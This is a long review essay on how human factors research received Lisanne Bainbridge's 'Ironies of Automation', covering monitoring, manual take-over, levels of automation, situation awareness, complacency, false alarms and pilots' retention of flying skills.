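# How human factors research received Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation", 1983 to 2020

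## What Bainbridge's 1983 paper argued

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is a five-page paper about what happens to the people who run a chemical plant, a power station or an aircraft once machines do most of the work. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing in the field of human factors, or ergonomics, which studies how people work with equipment and how to design it to suit them. In this literature, automation means that a machine, usually a computer, does something a person used to do. The operator is the person responsible for running the system, whether by hand or by overseeing its automation. Bainbridge argued that automation can increase the operator's problems because it takes away the easy parts of the job and, with them, the practice that the hard parts require. Designers had often hoped that it would eliminate the operator's mistakes.

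Bainbridge presented a first version of the paper at a conference on man-machine systems in Baden-Baden, West Germany, in September 1982. She later called it the "lowest of the low", an uninvited conference presentation. *Automatica*, a control engineering journal, received the manuscript that December. She revised it in May 1983, and the journal published it later that year as a "Brief Paper", by her account without peer review. It was reprinted in a 1987 book, *New Technology and Human Error*. Jens Rasmussen was one of the book's editors, and his influence on the paper was later disputed.

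Barry Strauch, formerly of the US National Transportation Safety Board, suggests two possible reasons why such a short paper was so widely read. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), he notes that Bainbridge's paper dealt with automated systems in general, while an otherwise similar 1980 paper covered only aviation. He adds that engineers may have been more willing by 1983 to hear about automation's drawbacks.

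### Three Mile Island and the automated cockpit

On March 28, 1979, mechanical failures at the Three Mile Island 2 nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began what could have been a minor incident. But the operators did not keep the emergency cooling running, and the reactor suffered severe damage. Several investigations blamed "operator error". According to Strauch, managers, designers and regulators then called for removing human operators from such systems.

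In *The Need For Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the operators' actions had made the accident serious but did not accept them as the fundamental cause. Training had left even senior operators unprepared for anything so confusing, and the written procedures could be read as recommending what the operators did. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned that operators elsewhere had wrongly switched off emergency cooling, but no new instructions followed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and there was no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

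The commission also reported that engineers had studied breaks in huge pipes at length and automated the response, because such breaks require action too fast for people. Small breaks develop slowly and their control may depend on operators, but engineers had given much less thought to what operators needed. Bainbridge would later describe a similar pattern, though she did not mention Three Mile Island or any other particular accident. The commission's evidence fits her picture of the designer only in part. She began from a designer who distrusts operators, whereas one official testified that the prevailing assumption in nuclear regulation was that the operator was "a force for good".

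Bainbridge drew explicitly on aviation research. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, doubted that automation could eliminate human error, and held that the question was no longer whether designers could automate a cockpit function but whether they should. One of their cases was a propeller airliner that left Los Angeles in March 1979. It had a device that turns the blades of a failed engine edge-on to the wind, partly to keep the crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A broken hose triggered the device on a healthy engine, the crew shut down the other engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

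Wiener and Curry had less evidence about the loss of flying skill. They knew of no accident in which investigators had cited it, but pilot trainers reported perceptible losses, and one training manager had doubled part of the training for first officers moving from a highly automated airliner to an older type. Much of the rest of the paper consists of questions, such as whether a person who only monitors detects failures better or worse than one who is controlling, and whether there is a "warmup" delay when a monitor takes control. Bainbridge proposed answers three years later, mostly by reasoning from what psychologists knew about skill and memory.

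### What automation leaves for the operator

Bainbridge began her paper by defining an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected", and a paradox as a "seemingly absurd though perhaps really well-founded statement". For the paradox, she quoted K. S. Bibby and three colleagues, who had told a control-engineering congress in 1975 that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them. Automated systems therefore remain systems of people and machines. Robert Charette, in IEEE Spectrum, credits Bibby's group with the ideas that Bainbridge expanded. Her own subject was why automation makes the work left to people harder.

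Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. She argues that designers make mistakes too, and that these can be a major source of operating problems. She had no figures for this. People who had collected them were reluctant to publish, she wrote, because the numbers are difficult to interpret. The designer also cannot remove the operator completely, because a person must still do whatever the designer cannot think how to automate. That person may be left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support in doing them.

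Automation typically leaves the operator with two duties. The first is to monitor the automation, a change in role that the engineer Thomas Sheridan had described as a shift from active to supervisory control. The second is to respond when the automation fails or reaches its limits, either by calling someone more experienced or by resuming direct control. Bainbridge discussed resuming direct control, or manual take-over, first because its difficulties also apply to monitoring.

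### Taking over by hand

An operator who ran a plant by hand for years, then spent a long time watching a computer run it, may have to take over if the computer fails while a vessel is heating up to a new temperature. Studies in a 1974 book by Edwards and Lees show that an experienced operator makes such a change with the minimum number of actions, and the temperature moves quickly and smoothly to its new level. The experienced operator knows how far to move a control (the gain) and when, without waiting to see the effect of each move. Engineers call this open-loop control. Under an inexperienced operator, the temperature swings above and below the target.

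Bainbridge argued that a once-experienced operator who has been monitoring an automated process may now be inexperienced. The skills most likely to fade are judging how large a correction to make and when to make it. The operator may, for example, turn the heat up too far, see the temperature overshoot, then cut back too hard and send it below the target. They must then wait for each reading before acting, and may not know whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last correction. Each action to counteract an earlier one adds to the workload. The usual actions may not work either, because something is probably wrong with the process if the operator had to take over. Bainbridge concluded that someone taking over needs more skill than the average operator and a lighter workload.

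The evidence for this chain is uneven. As Bainbridge described them, the studies in Edwards and Lees compared inexperienced operators with experienced ones, not the same people before and after a period of monitoring. She cited no source for her statement that physical skills deteriorate without use. Wiener and Curry had listed as open questions how quickly such skills deteriorate and whether periodic practice prevents it.

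Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge as well as manual skill. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and gave the example of a school subject that readers had passed an exam in and not thought about since. She also argued that operators learn how a process behaves only by using their knowledge and seeing the results, so classroom teaching alone is not enough. Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, which were "riding on their skills", and she worried that later generations would never have acquired those skills. Nobody could yet check this prediction in 1983.

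Bainbridge argued that operators who had kept their skill and knowledge could still be at a loss when taking over from a computer because they lacked what she called working storage, the operator's current mental picture of the process. This picture includes the predictions and plans the operator has formed by thinking about the readings, as well as the readings themselves, and it takes time to build. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over in a hurry doesn't have that time and acts on minimal information. Bainbridge cited her own 1970s research for the concept of working storage, but she inferred that lacking it would handicap an operator at take-over.

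### Watching the machine

Monitoring is harder than it may seem because it requires vigilance, which is sustained attention to a source of information on which very little happens. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the book *Workload Transition*, recounts how the research began with a wartime problem. British airborne radar observers, though trained and motivated, missed more and more submarines the longer they stayed on watch. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had people watch a clock-like pointer that moved in single steps and look for an occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and declined more gradually over the rest of the two hours.

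Bainbridge cited Mackworth for a stronger claim, that even a highly motivated person finds it "impossible" to keep up effective visual attention of this kind for more than about half an hour. Her remark about motivation has good support. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review by psychologists at Dalhousie University, reports that urging Mackworth's subjects to be especially attentive made no difference, whereas a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. The word "impossible" is harder to defend because the fall in accuracy was modest, though even a modest fall is serious if the missed signal is a reactor fault.

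A control room is also more complicated than Mackworth's laboratory. Wiener and Curry had already objected that vigilance experiments mostly tested simple perception, while a pilot checking fuel has to combine speed, distance and rate of consumption. Experiments with more complex displays have since had mixed results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one in which the performance of people watching three displays declined almost from the start. It also describes others, with 6 to 36 sources of signals, in which performance hardly declined over several hours, although people missed signals throughout.

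Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm must do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm breaks. The traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them write a log, but she objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She offered no study to support this objection or her claim that operators stop monitoring effectively once the automation has worked acceptably for a long time.

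Bainbridge's most serious objection to monitoring holds even if the operator is fully attentive. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, weighing more factors against more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Yet the plant may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, so if the two disagree, it is unclear which is right. This argument applies more to decisions than to their results. An operator who cannot reproduce the computer's calculation may still see that a vessel is overheating, though perhaps too late.

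Bainbridge used an anecdote to illustrate how automation affects operators' attitudes to their job. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators switched the process to manual. She thought the work was among the worst kinds of job because it was boring yet carried responsibility, and operators had no chance to acquire or keep the abilities that the responsibility demands. On the link between working conditions and health, she cited a study by Ekkers and colleagues, which she called preliminary and which reported only correlations.

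### Remedies and their difficulties

Bainbridge suggested remedies for most of these problems, but saw drawbacks in most of them. She argued that alarms are unavoidable wherever someone must notice a rare event quickly, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", although a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. Displays can show the target value beside the actual one, but if the computer can generate the targets, it should also be able to do the comparing, and the operator will not watch a screen on which failure is very unlikely. Artificial failures would keep operators alert, but would also teach them to distrust the system.

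Bainbridge also argued that automation should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is too late to correct. She cited Wiener and Curry's description of a Boeing 707 over the Atlantic whose autopilot disengaged so gently that the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.

For take-over itself, the choice depends on how fast things go wrong and what it costs to stop:

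| Situation | What Bainbridge advised | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically | Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot simply stop |
| The process can wait several minutes | Let the operator work out the fault and shut down by hand | The operator must first build up a picture of the process |
| Failure is less sudden, but time is short | Train responses until they are automatic, to buy time | It takes frequent practice on a realistic simulator, covering every category of failure |
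| Failure takes a few seconds | Rely on an automatic response, whatever it costs | If none is reliable enough and failure would be unacceptable, do not build the plant |

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift to preserve their skills. If that seemed laughable, they would need simulator practice instead. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she argued that training should teach general strategies for solving problems. Written procedures cannot cover every case, and she found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Operators get less practice on the job as automation improves, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment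 in training.

In the last part of the paper, Bainbridge discussed computers that support a human decision-maker. If the computer gives instructions and the operator only carries them out, the computer might as well act directly. Advice slows people down and gives them no practice in thinking. She speculated that operators might learn less about the plant from displays that fit their thinking perfectly, since people remember best what they have had to work at.

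Evidence on sharing the workload between operators and computers was thin and mixed. Bainbridge cited A. R. Ephrath for a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Her source was a talk at a 1980 NATO symposium, so readers had no written account to examine. A published study by Ephrath and L. R. Young found manual control better for a single task and an autopilot better in a complex cockpit simulator. Bainbridge inferred that help is most useful when workload is high, but people do not necessarily accept it under those conditions. She quoted a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko that operators let the computer do most of the assignment under light loads, but stepped in and overrode it much more often under heavy loads.

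## Supervisory control and the out-of-the-loop operator, 1983 to 1999

Since the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been studying the kind of job that Bainbridge described. He called it supervisory control, in which a person plans, instructs and monitors a computer that controls the process directly, and intervenes when needed. Sheridan and W. R. Ferrell wrote about it in a 1967 article on remote manipulation, the use of mechanical arms in places too dangerous for people. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain the term by comparing the person to a manager and the computer to staff who turn general instructions into detailed actions and report back in summary.

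### The supervisor's job

In *Automation*, Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. In a chemical plant, the supervisor might decide how fast a vessel should heat up, enter the schedule into the computer and watch the temperature follow it. If the temperature drifts, the supervisor works out why, takes over the heater if necessary, and remembers the episode when planning the next batch. Sheridan and Hennessy did not list diagnosis separately, but they included a time scale. Supervisors monitor and make small adjustments at very short intervals, but revise their plans from experience only over long ones.

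The ironies Bainbridge described mainly make it harder for supervisors to monitor, diagnose, intervene and learn. Her points about vigilance, unused knowledge and fading manual skill apply directly to the first three. The effect on learning is less obvious. A supervisor who seldom acts on the process has little experience to learn from, which in Sheridan's cycle should eventually make planning worse too.

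Bainbridge had less to say about programming and planning. She noted that people working by hand often see the effect of a mistake within seconds and correct it, but may miss the same kind of mistake when setting up automatic equipment that gives them poor feedback. On planning, she cited a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think.

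### Ten levels of automation

A level of automation is a position on a scale from full manual control to full computer control. Sheridan and W. L. Verplank published the best-known scale in a 1978 report on undersea vehicles and manipulators. Kaber and Endsley (1997) explain in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* that Sheridan and Verplank built ten levels by deciding whether the person or the computer "gets", "selects", "approves", "starts" and "tells".

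At level 1 the person does the whole job. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it chooses an action and informs the person in time to stop it. At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did, and at level 10 it decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal if Bainbridge was right about monitoring, because when a supervisor's attention lapses, a level 6 computer acts without waiting for approval.

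A single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. Shneiderman (2020) objects to this and puts the two on separate dimensions, so that a designer can aim for a high level of both. Sheridan himself, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, proposed in 2000 that designers choose a level of automation separately for each stage of a task.

### How Sheridan's work met Bainbridge's

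"Ironies of Automation" cites no work by Sheridan. For levels of human intervention in automated decisions, Bainbridge cited a 1981 chapter by W. J. Dellner instead. Sheridan did cite her, in the report of a two-day workshop on how to study supervisory control that he chaired in Florida in February 1983. The nine specialists there included Jens Rasmussen and Renwick Curry, co-author of the cockpit paper that Bainbridge drew on. In the report, Sheridan and Hennessy list questions on which designers need guidance. One is how a supervisor can develop or maintain the control skills needed when automatic systems fail, for which they cite the 1982 conference version of "Ironies of Automation".

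Elsewhere in the report they describe an operator torn between doing a job by hand to preserve skill and leaving it to the automation for efficiency. They recommend that the organisation adopt an explicit policy on this choice and apply it consistently when judging operators' performance. Bainbridge had suggested a period of manual control in every shift, but had not discussed how managers should treat an operator whose output suffered as a result.

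Like Bainbridge, Sheridan and his co-authors published a paper in *Automatica* in 1983. According to Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991) in *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors*, Sheridan's group discussed how far to automate by ranking the "degrees of assistance" a computer might give. The group had first presented the paper at a congress in Kyoto in 1981, a year before Bainbridge's conference talk, so its publication in the same journal is not evidence that she influenced it.

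Some of the evidence for her concerns was older still. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1976 British Steel evaluation of a hot strip mill, a plant that rolls heated steel into long sheets. They use it to show that when a computer runs the process and uses the person only to supply data or act on request, operators may have great difficulty telling whether the process is meeting its goals, spotting problems in the automatic system and taking over from it.

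### Controlling and monitoring compared

Wickens and Colin Kessel had a laboratory answer to one of Wiener and Curry's open questions. They found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an autopilot. This result supports Bainbridge's argument more directly than most of the studies she used, but she did not cite it. She did cite Ephrath and Young's chapter, which comes immediately before Wickens and Kessel's in a 1981 book on system failures to which she also contributed.

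Ephrath and Young's results were less clear-cut, because manual control was better in one setting and the autopilot was better in another. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore cite the choice between controller and monitor as an example of a question whose answer depends on the situation. Workload is a plausible reason, since a pilot who is busy flying by hand has less attention left for everything else. Ephrath and Young also observed, as Bainbridge reported, that people need time to shift from monitoring to controlling even when they choose when to shift.

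### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

In the 1990s researchers grouped these difficulties together as the out-of-the-loop performance problem: operators are less able to detect a failure and take over after automation has been doing the task. The loop is the cycle in which a person acts, sees the effect and acts again. Kaber and Endsley list four problems that occur when a person leaves it: vigilance declines, trust in the computer becomes excessive, manual skill decays, and the person loses situation awareness.

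Mica Endsley, an engineer, defined situation awareness in 1988 as perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a 2000 talk, she used the accident at Cali, Colombia, to show how a crew can lose situation awareness. The highly experienced crew entered "R" into the flight computer, expecting it to stand for a beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database the letter stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. The pilots took over a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. They then turned back towards their course while still descending. They knew their altitude, but nothing indicated that they understood how close it put them to the ground.

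Endsley and E. O. Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem in 1995. They gave people a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to a decision, did some of the work. They varied how much control people kept, then made the expert system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much control people kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

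Endsley and Kiris inferred from the pattern of results that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to gather the relevant facts and work out what they imply, whereas someone assessing a computer's choice can look at the same facts without doing that work. They had also considered lapses of vigilance, complacency (insufficient checking of automation that has usually worked well), and changes in the feedback people received.

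Endsley's concept of situation awareness is close to Bainbridge's working storage, the current mental picture of the process that she argued an operator lacks after only watching. But Endsley treated situation awareness as something a person has before making a decision, and counted the perception of individual facts as its first level. Bainbridge wrote that working storage consists of the results of predictions and decisions, including the operator's own future actions, and "not raw data". By her account, an operator who understands a situation perfectly but has not yet planned a response still lacks part of what taking over requires.

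Endsley's concept was easier to measure than Bainbridge's working storage. Kaber and Endsley describe a method in which the experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments and asks what the person perceives, understands and expects. Bainbridge's 1983 paper offered no comparable test.

### Testing the levels in between

If passive watching is the problem, an obvious remedy is to automate only part of the task. Endsley and David Kaber tried this with a new ten-level scale. They split a task into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, then assigned each part to the person, the computer or both:

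| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
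| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

They used "supervisory control" for level 9 alone, whereas Sheridan's term covers many of these arrangements.

In the experiment Kaber and Endsley describe, thirty university students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen and tried to eliminate them before they reached it. The students received rewards for boxes they eliminated and penalties for those they missed. There were always too many to eliminate, so they had to plan. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation "failed" three times, leaving the student to run everything by hand for a minute. In the other two the experimenters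 froze the screen three times to ask about situation awareness.

While the automation was working, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they did the planning and the computer helped to carry out the plan or carried it out alone. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that when the automation failed, people recovered worse if the computer had been carrying out the plan. In her 2000 talk, Endsley added that recovery was slowest when people had been able to queue up tasks in advance, which she thought left them furthest out of the loop. Automating the implementation therefore helped in normal running but hurt recovery from failures, much as Bainbridge had predicted for the easy parts of a job. Skills are unlikely to have decayed during a ten-minute trial, so the result fits Bainbridge's argument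 about working storage better than her argument about lost practice.

Other results fit the theory less well. Endsley and Kaber found that people did worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. This is a problem for the idea of keeping operators involved by having the computer offer suggestions. Kaber and Endsley thought that generating options might have overloaded people. Another difficulty with computer advice had come up at Sheridan's workshop. Sheridan and Hennessy warned that operators who cannot see the basis for a computer's answer may have to either reject it or give up responsibility for the decision.

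Endsley and Kaber's most surprising result was that students had lower workload and higher situation awareness when the computer selected the option, though their performance improved only slightly. A simple reading of the 1995 experiment suggests that giving up the choice should have made them more passive and less aware. They may have been more aware because having less to do gave them more time to look at the screen. The experiment cannot show whether this extra awareness would have helped in a failure, because the students answered the awareness questions in trials where the automation did not fail.

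Endsley and Kaber's reference list includes Wiener and Curry, Kessel and Wickens, and Sheridan and Verplank, but not Bainbridge. Their experiment is relevant to her claims, though they did not set out to test them. Endsley did cite the 1983 paper in her 2000 talk, for the point that automation helps least when workload is highest. This summary is loose, because Bainbridge also inferred that computer help is best used at such times.

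### Students and experienced operators

Sheridan's workshop had discussed the limits of such experiments long before Endsley and Kaber ran theirs. Sheridan and Hennessy accept college students as subjects for studies of basic perception and movement, but find them "very difficult to justify" in studies of decision making and problem solving. They cite an estimate that people typically need at least 100 to 400 hours of experience to develop a process operator's strategies. On very simple tasks, people often do most of their learning within five hours.

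The task also limits what Kaber and Endsley's experiment can show. They based their moving boxes on an earlier laboratory task by M. K. Tulga and Sheridan. Sheridan and Hennessy had recommended that earlier task for studying normal operation, but for faults they pointed to tasks in which people trace a failure back through a network of components. A student who suddenly has to eliminate boxes by hand doesn't have to diagnose a fault and has no reason to doubt the instruments. The experiment can show that a recent spell of automation slows a person down, and it can compare ten arrangements under the same conditions, which would be impossible in a working plant. But it cannot show how much skill an operator loses over years of monitoring, or whether long experience protects against the loss. Three failures in ten minutes are also unlike an event that an operator may meet once in a career. Full-scale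 simulators share that weakness, since people who expect a fault may behave differently.

There was a little evidence about experienced operators. Sheridan and Hennessy cite work by Neville Moray and colleagues on radar operators who directed fighter aircraft. Experienced operators were better than beginners at separating a detail from its surroundings, but this advantage shrank when they stopped actively controlling aircraft. This evidence is closer to the case of Bainbridge's formerly experienced operator than anything in the student experiments, although it concerns a general style of perception and not the ability to take over in an emergency. Much later, in *Performance, workload, and situation awareness in manual and automation-aided rendezvous and docking*, a study of spacecraft docking, Du, Niu and colleagues (2019) concluded that automation can impair several aspects of how highly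 experienced operators function.

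## Misuse, disuse and abuse of automation, and later tests, 1997 to 2020

In the experiments on levels of automation, the researchers decided how much the computer did. At work, operators often have some choice, such as whether to switch off an autopilot or ignore an alarm. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, reviewed research on how people make such choices. Their reference list includes "Ironies of Automation", in which Bainbridge mainly described an operator whom designers leave with an impossible job. She wrote only briefly about operators who add to the problem by relying on automation too much or too little, and Parasuraman and Riley gave them more attention.

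### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into four categories. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead operators to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse happens when designers automate functions, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for how it affects human performance.

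*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray that illustrates ordinary use. People ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically, and one subsystem failed periodically. Some people preferred manual control and others preferred automation, but few changed their choice during a session, even after a failure. An earlier theory had predicted that trust would collapse after a failure and recover slowly, which should have led people to switch.

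Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give cases of misuse and disuse. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley illustrated abuse with a railway accident. On January 6, 1996, a Washington Metro train ran into a standing train at Shady Grove station in Maryland. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the accident in *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996). The operator had not chosen to rely on the automation. Management had a policy of refusing manual control in bad weather, which Parasuraman and Riley saw as contributing to the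 collision.

Abuse is close to Bainbridge's point that designers leave operators with whatever they cannot automate. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that abuse tends to define the operator's roles as "by-products of the automation". But their category is broader, since it covers managers as well as designers and doesn't depend on anyone distrusting operators. A company may automate a task simply because doing so is cheap. Parasuraman and Riley also argued that abuse can promote misuse and disuse. If so, an investigator who finds that an operator ignored a warning still has to ask why the operator had stopped believing it.

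### What makes people rely on automation

Parasuraman and Riley identified trust, mental workload and risk as influences on whether people use automation. They thought people tend to use it when they trust it more than their own manual skill. Operators say they turn to automation when their workload is high, but experimenters who made tasks harder often found no change in how much people used it, possibly because deciding whether to use an aid and setting it up adds to that workload. These influences also interact, and people differ so much that it is hard to predict what any one operator will do.

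The same kind of aid can produce both misuse and disuse. In experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students viewed about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A computer aid also gave an answer. When students saw that answer before giving their own, they erred on 27 percent of trials in which the aid was wrong and 13 percent of those in which it was right. This pattern held whether the aid was accurate 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time.

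In other experiments, students answered first and saw the aid's answer afterwards. At the end they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for their own answers or the aid's on ten random trials. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81 percent chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to whether people see the computer's answer before forming their own. That is plausible, but the experiments also measured different decisions, one about letting a computer influence a quick judgement of a photograph and the other about letting it determine one's reward.

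### Why operators ignore alarms

Disuse often starts with false alarms. Designers of a warning system must decide how much evidence of danger should trigger it. A more sensitive setting misses fewer dangers but produces more false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley argued that designers often make this choice without considering the base rate, or how common the danger is.

The chance that an alarm is true is

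pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the base rate, d is the chance that the system detects a real danger, and f is the chance that it sounds when there is none. Suppose that danger is present in one check out of 1,000, the system detects 99 percent of dangers, and it gives a false alarm in 5 percent of safe checks. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 dangers, and the system will detect 99 of them. There will also be 99,900 safe checks, and about 4,995 of these will set off the alarm. Only 99 of some 5,094 alarms are true, or about 2 percent.

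Detecting more dangers hardly helps, because even if the system caught all 100, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be true. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If a stricter setting cut them to 0.5 percent of safe checks but detected only 90 percent of dangers, about 15 percent of alarms would be true. The system would then miss ten dangers instead of one, which may be unacceptable if each is a collision. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied the same reasoning to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They pointed out that collisions are so rare that most warnings may be false even with sensitive detectors and low false-alarm rates.

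This complicates Bainbridge's conclusion that automatic alarms must do the monitoring. She had worried about alarms that break, but an alarm that works as designed can also fail to protect anyone, because the operator has learned to ignore it. In the example, someone who ignored every alarm would be right 98 percent of the time, so telling operators to be more conscientious is unlikely to be enough. Parasuraman and Riley suggested alarms that show how likely the danger is, so operators could save their quickest response for the strongest warnings.

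### The complacency experiment

Bainbridge claimed that operators stop monitoring automation effectively once it has worked well for a long time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published what they described as the first empirical evidence of how such complacency affects performance. Earl Wiener, co-author of the 1980 cockpit paper, defined complacency in 1981 as a psychological state marked by "a low index of suspicion". Parasuraman and his colleagues measured its effects by counting how many automation failures people detected.

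Their subjects worked on a flight simulation in which an automated system dealt with malfunctions but sometimes failed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some subjects and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures. Parasuraman and Riley later wrote that in this type of simulation, people detected more than 70 percent of engine malfunctions when they did the monitoring by hand, but far fewer when automation did it and they had other tasks.

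The result supports Bainbridge's claim about monitoring and suggests that the "long time" can be as short as 20 minutes. It fits less well with her explanation, which relied on vigilance research. When monitoring was the only task, which should have made it most tedious, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They missed failures when they had other things to do. The problem therefore looks more like a decision about where to direct attention than an inability to sustain it. That decision is partly sensible, because a busy person should look less often at equipment that seldom fails, though the experiment does not establish how often would have been right.

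These findings make two of Bainbridge's suggestions more plausible. The group whose automation varied in reliability monitored it more closely, which supports her view that artificial failures would keep operators alert. Parasuraman and Riley also reported that briefly returning a task to manual control, which she had recommended for preserving skill, improved people's monitoring afterwards.

In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

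### Which flying skills pilots lose

Bainbridge's claim that skills fade without use was not tested with experienced operators until later. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which handles most of the navigation. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and scored the pilots' errors.

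The study does not cite Bainbridge. Casner and his colleagues took their hypotheses from a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The subjects kept most of their "hand-eye" skill at reading instruments and moving the controls, but became much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Evidence that different flying skills fade at different rates therefore existed twelve years before Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate.

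The airline pilots showed a similar pattern. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. Yet when they flew an arrival without either, they strayed significantly from only one of 48 assigned courses. They missed seven of 48 assigned speeds, compared with four when the autopilot was flying, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble when breaking off a landing and climbing away, a busier phase of flight. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

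Navigation was worse. None of the pilots practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer's route to refer to. When they had to do it, only one completed the arrival, approach and climb-out without a significant error:

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
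| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots could still operate the old equipment, but they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Casner told Inside Science that without the automation, "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it." That picture is close to Bainbridge's working storage. She was concerned with an operator who has had no time to build it, whereas these pilots seemed out of practice at building it.

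Casner and colleagues also introduced instrument faults after disabling the system that normally warns of them. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong but often did not work out what. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 strayed from their altitude, including all five who had not compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the "stick shaker", which vibrates the control column as a warning. Half set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instruments in airline training did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar faults. Bainbridge had seen much the same limit in simulators.

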